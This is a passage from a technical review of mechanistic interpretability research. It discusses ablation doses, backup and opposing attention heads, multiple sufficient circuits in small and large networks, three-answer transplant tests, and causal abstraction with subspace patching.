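They asked four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. Each prompt had a partner that differed only in the fact asserted, so that one was true and the other false. In each model, one or two "core" neurons accounted for 53–57% of the total effect on the verdict. Suppose a core neuron has activation *a* on a prompt and *a*′ on its partner. Let *m* be the midpoint of the two and Δ = *a*′ − *a*. Replacing the activation with any value *v* then amounts to a dose

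λ(*v*) = 2(*m* − *v*) / Δ

A dose of +1 leaves the neuron at its normal value. A dose of 0 sets it halfway between its values on the two prompts, where it favours neither answer, and a dose of −1 sets it to its value on the partner prompt.

Standard ablations give each prompt a different dose, which the researcher does not choose but can calculate from the formula. If the neuron's value is 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner, then *m* = 2 and Δ = −2. Setting the neuron to zero gives λ = 2 × 2 / (−2) = −2, which is well past neutral and pushes towards the wrong answer. If the values are 2.1 and 1.9, setting it to zero gives a dose of −20. Mean ablation is close to neutral on average, but its dose reached a magnitude of 5.1 on individual pairs. With values resampled from similar prompts, the dose is usually near +1 or −1, depending on whether the other prompt has the same answer.

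Ahmad and colleagues then measured how much other units contributed at each dose. They set the core neurons to λ, replaced a later unit's activation with its value on the partner prompt, and recorded how far the margin fell. This contribution *E* is positive if the unit supports the right answer and negative if it opposes it. For doses between −1 and +1, they found that

*E*(λ) = own + γλ

where "own" is the unit's contribution at the neutral dose and the slope γ is fixed. They call units with a negative slope counterweights and units with a positive slope relays. In one Qwen neuron the own term is about −1.8 and the slope about −1.2. Its contribution is therefore about −3.0 in the normal run, −1.8 with the core neutral and −0.6 with the core reversed. Between these doses the neuron never helps, although it does come to support the right answer at doses well beyond −1. It only opposes the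 right answer less as the core's signal fades, and an experimenter who looked only at the change might easily call this compensation.

Of 81 units downstream of the core, 68 (52 counterweights and 16 relays) had a slope reliably different from zero. Units tended to respond more strongly when their input weights better matched the core's output weights (rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82). This is good evidence that the connection exists before ablation.

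The evidence that the response is linear is weaker. The count of 68 comes from a test of whether the slope is zero, which doesn't show whether the response is linear. Ahmad and colleagues fitted each line to three doses and used it to predict the response at two doses in between, which explained 65–91% of the variation, depending on the model. But a slightly curved line through the same three points predicted the response at the new doses with about a sixth of the error. They acknowledge that their data show a smooth response but not specifically a linear one. Beyond a dose of −1, the response flattens and the law fails.

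Each point is also an average over hundreds of prompt pairs, so a unit that switched on abruptly, but at a different dose on each prompt, would still produce a fairly smooth average. The main study measured one task at one token, and the researchers chose units whose weights promote or suppress words such as "true" and "lie", so the ratio of counterweights to relays may not be typical.

### Backups or released opposition

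The indirect-object circuit contains opposition of this kind. Wang and colleagues had found two heads that lower the score of the right name, and *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explains how the stronger one works. If earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared in the text, this head attends to that word and lowers its score. After "All's fair in love and", for example, it lowers the score of "love", which makes "war" more likely. In the indirect-object task, the name movers predict "Mary", which is already in the sentence, so the head lowers its score. When the name movers are removed, the head has less to suppress. The two opposing heads accounted for 39% of the self-repair.

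McDougall and colleagues found that backup heads, unlike the opposing heads, attend less to a name while the name movers are copying it and raise the score of the names they attend to. Removing the name movers therefore makes the opposing heads suppress names less and the backup heads copy them more.

Ahmad and colleagues tested their law on the same circuit, dosing two of the three name movers. Seven of the ten later heads they could test followed the law, all with negative slopes. The suppressing head's slope was −0.89, and the backup heads' slopes were between 0 and −0.13. The researchers conclude that the reported backup is "the release of a coupling already active in the clean model".

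A negative slope for a backup head means that its contribution rises as the name movers' signal falls. This could happen because the head's opposition to the answer fades or because its support grows, so distinguishing the two requires knowing whether the head opposed the answer in the first place. Gong and colleagues measured the backup heads' combined direct contribution at +0.57 logits in the normal run and +1.68 after removing the name movers. As a group, the backups already supported the right answer, so there was no net opposition to release. Because they were already active in the normal run, the name "backup" is slightly misleading.

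A small calculation shows which experiments separate the two explanations. Rushing and Nanda give the example of a part that adds some amount to a score while a later part, responding to it, takes back 70%. Let the first part add 1 logit. In the backup version, the second part adds nothing normally and 0.7 when the first is missing. In the opposition version, it subtracts 0.7 normally and nothing when the first is missing. The changes in the margin are:

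| Intervention | Backup | Released opposition |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the first part | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Remove the second part | 0 | +0.7 |
| Remove both | −1.0 | −0.3 |
| Remove the first, hold the second at its normal value | −1.0 | −1.0 |

Removing the first part has the same effect in both versions, so the most common experiment cannot distinguish them. Holding the second part at its normal value, which Gong and colleagues call freezing, cannot either. In their experiment, freezing the documented backups after removing the name movers led to a further loss of 0.57 logits. This shows that the change in those heads causes some of the repair, but the result would have been similar if the heads had been reducing their usual effect.

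Joint damage exceeds the sum of the separate effects by 0.7 logits in both versions, so this excess doesn't help distinguish the two explanations either, and the figure of 1.9 is compatible with both. Measuring only how much a head's direct contribution changes has the same weakness. When Gong and colleagues ranked heads this way, the suppressing head repeatedly appeared among the top eight.

The second and third rows of the table separate the explanations. If removing the second part alone raises the margin, that part was opposing the answer. If removing it after the first part is gone lowers the margin further, it was supplying a replacement. The conditional score combines these two measurements. A part that only opposes the answer gets a negative score, because its effect shrinks when the first part is missing. A high score is therefore evidence for a backup, but the score measures only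 the size of a change, so confirming a backup also requires checking that the margin falls. In GPT-2 small, the evidence suggests that both mechanisms operate at once.

A backup could switch on abruptly or respond gradually. Gong and colleagues found that the more of the name movers they removed, the more the backups contributed, which suggests a gradual response and fits the dose experiments. Settling the question would require measuring each head's contribution at many doses on individual prompts, because an average over prompts can look gradual even if a head switches on abruptly in each one.

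### What this means for necessity

If a backup takes over, the removed part is not necessary for the capacity in this network under this ablation, even though it may do the job in every normal run. Something more general may still be necessary, such as having at least one head that copies the name. To support that claim, a researcher has to remove the part and all its backups at once and show that the capacity fails.

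If ablating a part also removes opposition that the part provoked, the small effect correctly measures how much the answer depends on the part. The part added 1 logit and provoked 0.7 logits of opposition, so removing it lowers the answer's logit by only 0.3. The direct effect of 1 logit is misleading because it leaves out the opposition. The capacity survives because the rest of the network supported the answer all along, not because the network has a spare for this part.

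Both explanations weaken conclusions from small effects much more than conclusions from large ones. If the model fails when a part is missing, any compensation was not enough, and the part was necessary under that intervention. However, intervening on a core neuron at a dose of −2 tests whether the model can withstand a strong signal for the wrong answer, which is harder than doing without the neuron's information. Showing that the information itself is necessary requires a dose near zero.

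The evidence indicates that the name movers are the main source of the name in a normal run of GPT-2 small on these sentences. The model can usually still produce the name without them because other heads copy it and two heads that normally work against it do so less. Wang and colleagues' checks suggest that even this account is incomplete. They searched for groups of heads whose removal would affect the 26-head circuit and the full model differently, and found that the resulting margins differed by up to 3.09 logits, or 87% of the original margin.

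## Several sufficient mechanisms in the same network

Researchers found the backup heads in GPT-2 small because they had already identified the name movers and knew to remove them. A network may contain many other sets of parts that could each produce the same answer. The most direct way to find them is to list every candidate, which is possible only in a very small network.

### Every explanation of a very small network

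Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the criteria interpretability researchers use are strict enough to leave only one explanation. They trained a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. They then enumerated explanations in two ways.

One way to look for mechanisms is to find the circuit first and then interpret it. A program listed every sub-network that connects the inputs to the output and tested whether each one still computed XOR with the rest of the network deleted. It found 85 circuits that did so without error. For each neuron in these circuits, the program then looked for a threshold that would divide the activations into 0s and 1s so that the neuron behaved as a logic gate (such as AND or OR) acting on the neurons that feed it.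 When several gates fitted, it counted each possibility. The 85 circuits had 45,543 consistent interpretations in total, an average of 535.8 each.

The other way starts with an algorithm and looks for neurons that could carry its intermediate results. One algorithm for XOR is "at least one input is 1, and not both". The program replaces the chosen neurons' activations with their activations on another input, and checks that the network's output matches the algorithm's when the corresponding intermediate result is copied from that same input. Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms on this network and found 159 mappings from intermediate results to neurons that passed this test for every pair of inputs, including some for each algorithm.

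They then repeated the exercise on many networks, with hidden layers of two to five neurons. The median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when they started with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started with algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one valid mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. The circuit counts are underestimates because the program skipped the larger circuits to save time.

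Networks with three neurons per hidden layer had significantly fewer explanations as the number of logic gates they were trained to compute at once rose from one to four, with no clear change after that. Presumably a network that computes more gates has less spare capacity.

Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. They could enumerate circuits only in its last few layers, which had three neurons each, and found 3,209 there. Any working circuit in the earlier layers can be joined to each of these. The complete set of earlier layers presumably counts as one, since it reproduces its own output, so the whole network should have at least 3,209 valid circuits.

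### Overlap, duplicates and relabelling

These totals combine quite different things. A second XOR network, which Méloux and colleagues describe in detail, shows two of them. Call the neurons in its first hidden layer *P*, *Q* and *R*, and the inputs *x* and *y*. Two of the algorithms that fit the network are

(*x* OR *y*) AND NOT (*x* AND *y*)

NOT ((*x* AND *y*) OR NOT (*x* OR *y*))

In the first, *Q* stands for "not both inputs are 1" and either *P* or *R* stands for "at least one input is 1". In the second, *Q* stands for "both inputs are 1" and either *P* or *R* stands for "neither input is 1". The formulas are logically equivalent and differ only in what each neuron's 0 and 1 mean, so choosing between them is a matter of labelling. Whether to choose *P* or *R* is a question about the network, which further experiments on those two neurons could investigate.

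The same parts will always have competing descriptions. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that every circuit has at least one interpretation, the circuit itself, and that describing it at another level of abstraction gives another. This makes the figure of 535.8 less alarming.

The 85 circuits may also represent far fewer than 85 mechanisms, because the count includes circuits that contain one another. If seven connections make no difference to the output, each can be included or left out, so one working circuit is counted as 2⁷ = 128 circuits. All of them share the connections that produce the output.

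Two circuits are true duplicates if they use separate parts and the network can still do the task after losing either one, but not both. A circuit's perfect score in isolation doesn't establish this, because it shows only what the circuit does when the rest of the network is removed.

Méloux and colleagues also found several valid explanations in untrained networks that happened to compute a logic gate. This suggests that multiple explanations arise partly because the criteria for a valid explanation are permissive, and not because training creates spare mechanisms.

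### Disjoint sets of neurons that flip an answer

Yavuz enumerated the subsets of small groups of neurons in Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B, though nobody can enumerate the circuits of a whole language model. The test used only the two-step questions where a model answered both single steps and the combined question correctly, with a margin of at least 1 logit. This left 11, 11 and 10 questions for the three models.

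For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations at the last token of the prompt with those recorded when the model was given only the first step, such as who the main character of *The Lion King* is. The model then preferred the intermediate name, here "Simba", in 10 of 11, 10 of 11 and 8 of 10 questions. Patching 12 random neurons never had this effect.

The patch typically raised the intermediate name's logit by 4.1 and lowered the correct answer's by 3.7, so it pushed the models towards "Simba" as well as away from "Scar". But some of this effect was general disruption, because activations from an unrelated two-step question also removed 85–92% of the margin in a typical case.

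Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. The smallest subset that flipped an answer had one to six neurons in Qwen, one to eight in Llama and one to seven in Gemma. Among the questions whose answers the full group flipped, 3 of 10 in Qwen, 7 of 10 in Llama and 7 of 8 in Gemma had two minimal flipping subsets with no neuron in common.

Patching either subset is enough to change the answer, but that doesn't show that either subset is enough to produce it. The result is therefore not evidence that these models have two separate mechanisms for answering the question. The number of separate subsets that can flip the answer depends on the margin, even when the neurons do the same thing. Suppose patching each of the 12 neurons lowers the margin by 1 logit, and the effects add up. If the margin is 3.5, any four neurons flip the answer, so the group contains three separate subsets that do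 so. If the margin is 7.5, it takes eight neurons, and any two subsets of eight must overlap.

Yavuz's data are consistent with this. The effects were roughly additive. Among questions with a margin below 4 logits, 13 of 15 had disjoint flipping subsets, compared with 4 of 13 among those with larger margins. Yavuz presents the link as exploratory because Yavuz chose the cut-off after seeing the Qwen results. Yavuz also notes that questions with small margins may differ in other ways.

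The counts also depend on which 12 neurons Yavuz selected. The selection procedure favoured neurons with large individual effects, so it could have missed neurons that matter only in combination, and it ignored earlier tokens. Yavuz identified the disjoint subsets from the margin alone. He checked the text the model wrote only for the Lion King question in Qwen, where the four subsets tested all produced "Simba" but contained the same two neurons.

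### Two circuits for one task

To show that a network contains several sufficient mechanisms, researchers need to find several circuits that can each produce the answer on their own. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for such circuits in GPT-2 on the indirect-object task. Their program gives every connection between the model's parts an on–off switch. It adjusts the switches to keep the answers right, use few connections, and leave the rest of the network unable to do the task. When searching for a second circuit, it is also penalized for reusing connections from the first.

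The two resulting circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, each about 4% of the total. With everything else set to zero, both chose the right name every time. They shared 96 connections, or 4.1% of those in either circuit. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46. On eight other benchmarks, most of them testing grammar, pairs of circuits scored between 91% and 100% and overlapped by 5–11%. Across 20 searches on the indirect-object task, 7,382 connections appeared in at least one circuit, but only 11 appeared in every circuit.

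Chen and colleagues argue that these circuits, unlike backup heads, are alternatives that are already active when the model runs normally. But their measurements show that although each circuit works in isolation, neither makes up for the loss of the other. When they removed the first circuit and kept the rest of the network, including the second circuit's remaining 1,193 connections, accuracy fell to 46.2%, roughly what guessing between two names would give. When they removed the second circuit instead, accuracy fell to 45.8%.

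One likely reason is that the shared connections, though few, have a large effect. All 11 together scored over 90% on their own, and three of them alone scored 86.7%. These three form a path from the input through the first MLP and one attention head in layer 10 to the output.

McDougall and colleagues studied that head, which lowers the score of words already in the text. The path gives it the words to act on but none of the information it normally uses to decide where to attend, so it probably attends to all the words about equally and suppresses each name according to how often it occurs. "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once, so "Mary" ends up with the higher score. If this is right, the smallest circuit produces the correct answer with a head that works against that answer in a normal run, and a sufficient circuit can be very different from the mechanism the network normally uses.

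Chen and colleagues also tested whether the three connections are necessary. Removing any one from the full network left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two lowered it to about 31%. This is odd because removing one connection already breaks the path, so removing a second must lower accuracy through other connections of the same parts.

When the researchers barred the search from using any of the three connections, the circuits it found averaged 52.3% on the full task. But when they treated the two possible orders of the names as separate tasks, the search found small circuits that worked well without them. Whether the connections look indispensable therefore depends on how broadly one defines the task.

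Counting the possible subsets of connections also gives a reason to expect many circuits. Suppose a circuit's margin is the sum of fixed contributions from its connections. Forty connections have 2⁴⁰ subsets, or about 1.1 trillion. If all their margins lie between −20 and 20 logits, each interval of 0.001 logits contains about 27 million subsets on average. Many different subsets must then have almost the same margin, and small differences don't change the answer unless the margin is close to zero. Chen and colleagues prove a more general version, assuming the network is approximately linear near the inputs in question. Their theorem is about which circuits exist and doesn't establish whether the network uses more than one of them.

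### Circuits that change with word frequency

Differences between circuits may come from the search rather than the network. Chen and colleagues got different circuits from ACDC, a standard search method, just by changing the order in which it visited the attention heads. Only about half of a typical circuit's connections appeared in every run.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) examined this possibility most thoroughly, using a word-copying task. Each prompt contained five random words, a target word, ten distractors and then the same five words again, and the model had to produce the target. Four conditions each used words from a different band, grouped by how common the words were in the training data, and a fifth mixed the bands. The researchers ran ACDC three times per condition on each of five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters,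 and extracted 75 circuits.

Circuits from different word-frequency bands differed. In the largest model, pairs from different bands overlapped by 36.6% on average, but pairs from the same band overlapped by only 38.5%, so most of the variation was unrelated to word frequency.

Three further tests showed that the differences between bands hardly affected what the circuits did:

- Some connections appeared in the circuit for only one condition. When added to the connections common to all conditions, they raised accuracy on the other conditions by 81–97% as much as on their own.
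- In the four larger models, connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the gap between the common core and a full circuit.
- Copying the residual stream at the last token from a prompt in one band to a prompt in another made those four models output the source prompt's target at least 94% of the time, almost exactly as often as copying within a band.

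Removing a circuit reduced the models' accuracy to zero or close to it, so no intact duplicate was available to take over. These 75 circuits therefore look like overlapping samples from one mechanism, with a shared core and some interchangeable connections around it.

A finding of no difference is convincing only if the method can detect a difference where one exists. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained ten tiny transformers on a task with two rules. Depending on the first token, the model had to either copy from the prompt or recall a fixed, memorised answer. In six of them, ablating attention heads impaired copying but not recall, and ablating MLPs impaired recall but not copying, which is a double dissociation. The same search then produced circuits that overlapped by 21% between the two rules, compared with 79% between repeated searches on one rule. Connections specific to one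 rule gave no benefit on the other.

The circuits in this study consist of connections between whole heads and MLPs, so the bands could still differ in which features those parts use. The researchers repeated only some of the tests on a second task, subject–verb agreement, where connections again transferred well between bands.

Mahale disputes that different circuits are interchangeable. In the study of analysts' choices on GPT-2 small, two circuits were right equally often, but not on the same examples. They were both right or both wrong on 60% of examples, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.015, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

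Part of the disagreement arises because a third of Mahale's circuits had only ten connections. The smallest circuits were right about half the time, and a circuit that only guesses is not an alternative mechanism for the task. Still, kappa stayed below 0.05 even for the largest circuits, which were 95% accurate, so circuit size cannot fully explain the disagreement. Bayat Makou and colleagues reported that their circuits agreed on 78–93% of examples in the larger models. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because two unrelated circuits that are each right 90% of the time would agree on 82%. Their case depends much more on the transfer and copying tests, which Mahale did not run.

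### Whether an explanation has to be unique

Méloux and colleagues consider the possibility that uniqueness doesn't matter. On a pragmatic view, an explanation is good if it lets people predict and control a system, and several explanations can do this at once. They cite a dispute over a method that searches for meaningful directions in a network's activations. Makelov and colleagues objected that the method can work by activating dormant pathways, and so misrepresent the network. Wu and colleagues replied, among other things, that the method's explanations still support prediction and control.

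This reply works well for rival descriptions that differ only in their labels. Physicists don't need to choose between the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which start from different basic quantities but predict the same results. The two XOR formulas are a similar case.

The reply is much weaker for duplicate mechanisms, because explanations that agree on every test so far can give different predictions for the next one. In the OR network, the circuit {*A*} correctly predicts every normal run but not the effect of removing *A*. Someone who wanted to delete a dangerous ability from a model would make the same error by removing only one of two mechanisms for it. Prediction and control are reasonable standards, but an explanation has to meet them for the interventions people plan to make.

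Yavuz's results show that a successful intervention on a group of neurons can be largely specific to one question. The ranking of subsets by effect hardly changed when Yavuz reworded a question (correlations of 0.97–0.98), but the same neurons had only 5–12% of their original effect on other two-step questions.

Toy networks may exaggerate the problem. A network that computes XOR has only four basic inputs, so an explanation has few cases to fit. The number of explanations also fell as networks learned more tasks, which suggests that language models might have fewer per task because they learn so many. But the number rose steeply with network size, and language models are enormous. Méloux and colleagues reply that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scale has to show why. The later studies support them on circuits, since they found many different sufficient ones in GPT-2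 and Pythia. Those studies don't support the stronger claim that these models contain many independent mechanisms for one task, because removing a whole circuit usually removed the ability.

Extra criteria can narrow the set of candidate explanations, though some work better than others. Preferring the smallest circuit helps little because it can't decide between two pathways of equal size, like those in the OR network. Méloux and colleagues add that it would be strange to reject an entirely different explanation because it has one more neuron.

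Requiring a circuit to reproduce more of the model's behaviour narrows the candidates more effectively. Chen and colleagues compared two objectives using the same search method. When circuits only had to get the indirect-object answer right, the least similar pair overlapped by 6%. When they had to match the model's probabilities for every word in its vocabulary, the least similar pair overlapped by 34%. The stricter objective does not identify a unique circuit, but it excludes many that can only choose between two names.

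Stability is another candidate. According to *Certified Circuits* (2026), a basic weakness of current methods is that swapping in equivalent examples can produce a substantially different circuit. Keeping only the connections that recur across searches addresses this problem. In the largest Pythia model, circuits from different bands overlapped by 37%, but the sets of connections that recurred in at least three conditions overlapped by 66%.

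Circuits built from larger parts can also look unique without being informative about the task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* found that circuits built from whole attention heads and MLPs are consistent between examples of a task, but largely because circuits for unrelated tasks use the same MLPs. Circuits built from single neurons differ between tasks, but they also vary from one example to the next.

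The number of sufficient circuits can also depend on how much error researchers tolerate. *ApproxBrain* simulates walking in the fly nervous system, where a published circuit keeps three interneurons besides the inputs and the motor neurons. Removing any of the three stops the simulated walking. When the researchers allowed an average loss of 0.05 on their 0-to-1 scale, they found no other sufficient circuit of that size. At 0.10, at least three circuits of that size were sufficient, because another neuron could partly substitute for one of the originals. The researchers did not try every possible set of three interneurons, and they make no claim about real flies. They conclude that sufficiency belongs to a family of circuits, which researchers can specify only by stating the task and the tolerance.

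## From a part that matters to the computation it performs

A researcher can show that removing a part makes a model fail, that the damage is selective and that no backup takes over, and still not know what the part does. More than one account of its role may remain, as with Goodfire's Lion King neurons. To choose between two accounts, a researcher needs an experiment where the accounts predict different results. Ablation usually isn't one, because both accounts predict that the model will fail.

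### A finished answer or an ingredient

*Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (He and Wu, 2026) describes a simple case in which two modules of a network exchange messages. The source module stores who holds each object, and the receiver module stores people's locations. The network can identify where the football is until the researchers cut the channel between the modules.

The source may be sending the holder's name, which the receiver looks up in its own memory. He and Wu call this recombination. Or the source may also have access to the locations and send the answer itself, which the receiver passes on. They call this relay. Cutting the channel lowers accuracy in both cases, so the ablation doesn't show whether the message contains the name or the answer.

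Ordinary activation patching can also fail to distinguish relay from recombination. Suppose that in the original input Jeff has the football and is in the room, while Bill is in the hospital. In a second input, the donor, Bill has the football and is still in the hospital. If researchers copy the donor's message into the original run, relay predicts "hospital" because that is the donor's answer. Recombination also predicts "hospital" because the receiver looks up Bill's location.

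He and Wu's solution is to change the locations in the donor as well:

| What the receiver does with the donor's message | Bill is in the hospital in both inputs | Bill is in the kitchen in the donor |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | room | room |
| Relays it | hospital | kitchen |
| Recombines it with its own memory | hospital | hospital |

With the second donor, each account predicts a different answer. "Hospital" is wrong for each input on its own, and He and Wu call it the hybrid answer.

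The researchers checked this test on four small reference networks whose design fixes the computation. In the two relay networks, only the source could work out the answer. In the two recombination networks, the source sent information about the person and the receiver read its own records. All four networks answered every question correctly with their channel intact and did badly without it. After the transplant, the relay networks gave the donor's answer and the recombination networks gave the hybrid answer in all 4,096 cases.

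The main subject was AFGW, a language model with 6.9 million parameters whose modules communicate only through a shared "workspace" that sends every module the same message. The design follows global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to specialised processes. Four trained versions answered 98% of two-step questions about new combinations of facts. Switching off the workspace lowered their accuracy on these questions by 69 to 78 percentage points, but lowered accuracy on one-step questions by at most 2.3 points.

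That effect is large and selective, but relay and recombination explain it equally well. The transplant distinguished between them, producing the hybrid answer in 97.2% of 2,048 cases, the donor's answer in 1.0% and the original answer in 0.7%. Without the transplant, the models gave the hybrid answer in 0.4% of cases.

Two further interventions showed how the message acts. The receiver finds a record by forming a query, a vector it compares with each record. When the researchers left the transplanted message in place but restored the receiver's original query, the receiver gave its original output in 2,047 of 2,048 cases. When they kept the original message and installed only the changed query, the receiver gave the transplant's output in 2,047 cases. The message therefore changes which person's record the receiver looks up.

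Knowing the architecture would not have been enough to predict this. He and Wu trained two more models that differed only in their training data. For one, they scrambled the receiver's answer records so that only the source could compute the answer. Both models answered at least 511 of 512 questions correctly and failed without the workspace, and an ordinary patch moved both to the donor's answer every time. The three-answer transplant gave the donor's answer in 511 of 512 cases for the model with scrambled records and the hybrid answer in all 512 for the other. Scrambling the records in a quarter of the training examples was enough to make four more models rely mostly on relay.

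### A replaceable channel and an unused one

A network can also use a channel that looks unimportant under ablation. He and Wu added a second route between the two memory-reading modules and trained two models with the workspace set to zero on half of the examples. Zeroing the workspace after training reduced the models' correct answers by only 22 and 6 out of 512. But transplanting a workspace message changed 76 and 134 answers to the hybrid, compared with 3 and 2 for random changes of the same size.

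Zero ablation had so little effect because training had prepared the models for it. Replacing the workspace's content with content from another input made the models lose 96 and 84 correct answers. Spoofing probably caused some of this loss, so the loss may overstate how much the models need the workspace. The transplant is better evidence because it changed answers to the particular alternative that recombination predicts. It changed only a minority of them, as one would expect if the second route carries some of the same information.

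Zeroing gave a similar result for a channel that was idle. In another pair of models, one module could read all the facts, so nothing had to cross between modules. Zeroing everything that the modules received from the workspace left 2,017 of 2,048 answers correct. In this pair, substituting a donor's broadcast changed none of the 2,048 outputs. Ablation alone would not have distinguished the idle channel from the replaceable one.

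To use the three-answer test, a researcher must know where the message is and which part of the model reads it, and must be able to write inputs for which the candidate computations give different answers. The test can only choose among computations that somebody has thought of. He and Wu made it work in Qwen2.5-1.5B, an ordinary pretrained model, but at a place they had arranged in advance. The model first named an owner, then looked that name up in a table of locker codes. Transplanting the representation of the name raised the number of hybrid answers from 12 to 71 out of 128. Running the test on the Lion King neurons would first require finding out which later parts of the model read them.

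### Four kinds of evidence about a head

Most claims about what an attention head does rest on several kinds of evidence at once, which might seem to remove the problem. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, tested whether they do, using three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families. The tasks were arithmetic, comparison, properties of digits, dates and clock times. Quirke asked four questions about a head:

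- Necessity: does removing the head damage the task?
- Decodability: can a simple classifier read information about the task from the head's activation?
- Repair: after the ablation, does restoring the head's own activation on the same prompt undo the damage?
- Transfer: does copying the activation into a different prompt make the model perform the computation that the first prompt requested?

Researchers often assign a head a role once they have positive answers to the first three questions. Transfer is a harder test because the supposed content has to keep its effect in a new context.

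Clock-time arithmetic in Qwen looked like a favourable case. Removing five selected heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875 nats, making that answer about 6.5 times less probable. The largest loss on any other kind of task was 0.486 nats. A classifier given the activations of selected heads in Qwen identified the kind of task in the prompt with 77–91% accuracy, depending on the task. Restoring the leading head's activation at the prompt's tokens repaired 82% of the damage from removing the head, while restoring it at the answer's tokens repaired only 6%. These results suggest that the head registers the request to add or subtract before the model answers.

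Quirke then copied this head's activation from a prompt about adding hours into a matched prompt about subtracting them. The log-probability of the addition prompt's answer rose by 1.209. This does not by itself show that the head transferred addition, because copying the activation from another prompt that asked for the same computation as the target raised the log-probability of the source prompt's answer by 1.338. Answers that belonged to neither computation, including ones in an impossible format, also became more likely. The head was apparently carrying general information about the source prompt. This is plausible because the head is in the first layer, where heads work directly on the words rather than on results from earlier layers.

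Other heads failed in different ways. In Llama, Quirke restored two heads involved in comparing numbers at the prompt's tokens, which repaired 95% and 104% of the damage, but copying them into a prompt with the opposite comparison slightly lowered the answer score that should have risen. In Qwen, an ablation chosen for its effect on arithmetic made about 9% of arithmetic answers wrong, but it also made 10% of answers wrong on a control task, mostly clock times. The head responsible for most of this ablation's effect seems to help the model output an answer and to have no special connection with arithmetic.

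None of the heads that Quirke put through the full transfer test met all four criteria. The test covered roughly 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task, with 25 prompts per task. Quirke did not calculate confidence intervals for these earlier transfer results. The test also covered only individual attention heads, so MLPs, directions in the residual stream or groups of heads could still carry a transferable state.

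To see whether the method could detect a transferable state, Quirke tried it on a known "function vector", an average activation that represents a task shown by examples. The vector raised the success rate from 27% to 80% when added to a prompt that didn't say what to do, but had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite. The head experiments resemble the second case. In a tiny purpose-built model, the method did override an explicit instruction, succeeding 94% of the time compared with 33% for the strongest random control. However, only one of three training runs produced a model with a suitable state to move. Quirke therefore doesn't conclude that the real models lack transferable states.

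A head that fails the transfer test may still take part in the computation. In AFGW, the message "Bill" led to "hospital" only because the receiver had Bill's location in memory, and a receiver with a different location in memory would give a different answer to the same message. A head may likewise supply information whose effect depends on the rest of the prompt. Quirke's results count against the claim that these heads hold a portable instruction such as "add", and they show that necessity, decodability and repair together aren't enough to establish such a claim.

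### Matching a network to an algorithm

He and Wu compared three computations on one kind of question, while causal abstraction is a general theory of when a simple algorithm correctly describes what happens inside a network. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) presents it as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability. Roughly, an algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if the network's internal states can be mapped to the algorithm's variables so that intervening on matching parts of the two always has matching effects.

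Their worked example is a task with two pairs of shapes. The answer is True if both pairs match or neither does, and False otherwise. An obvious algorithm computes

*Y*₁ = (first pair matches), *Y*₂ = (second pair matches), answer = (*Y*₁ equals *Y*₂)

Suppose a researcher thinks that a group of neurons carries *Y*₂. The original input is pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square, so *Y*₁ is True, *Y*₂ is False and the answer is False. A second input is square, pentagon, triangle, triangle, so *Y*₁ is False, *Y*₂ is True and the answer is again False. The researcher copies the group's activations from the second input into the run on the original. If the neurons do carry *Y*₂, the network should behave as if both pairs matched and output True. Like "hospital" in the football case, this is an answer that neither input would produce on its own.

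Interchange accuracy summarises many such experiments:

interchange accuracy = share of interchange interventions after which network and algorithm give the same output

If the two inputs in every pair are identical, the swap changes nothing and the measure reduces to ordinary accuracy. With three shapes in four places there are 81 inputs, so swapping one variable gives 81² = 6,561 pairs of inputs to test. Geiger and colleagues built a network by hand that passed every test, including swaps of both variables at once. A score of 100% means the algorithm predicts the network's behavior under all the interventions tested. Lower scores are harder to interpret, especially on a task with two possible answers, where guessing gets about half right.

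In a trained network the variables rarely correspond to separate groups of neurons. A method called distributed alignment search therefore learns a rotation of the activations, so that a variable can correspond to a direction across many neurons. A researcher then patches only along that direction. If *v* is a direction of length 1, and *p* and *p*′ are the amounts of *v* in the original activation *h* and in the one from the other input, the new activation is

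*h* + (*p*′ − *p*)*v*

Everything perpendicular to *v* keeps its original value. This lets researchers find variables spread over many neurons. But the training selects the direction for its effect on the answer, even if the network doesn't normally use that direction to produce its answers.

### The dispute over patched directions

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how a search for such directions can mislead. Their toy network takes a number *x*, computes three hidden values (*x*, 0, *x*) and outputs twice the second plus the third, which equals *x*. The first value varies with the input but does not affect the output. The second would affect the output if it changed, but it is always zero, so they call it dormant. The network therefore passes *x* to the output only through the third value.

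If the original input is *x* = 1 and the other is *x* = 5, the first hidden value differs by 4 between them. Patching along the direction halfway between the first two values splits this difference, adding 2 to each. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the patch had copied the working part. The patch produces this output by setting the second value to 2, which no input does.

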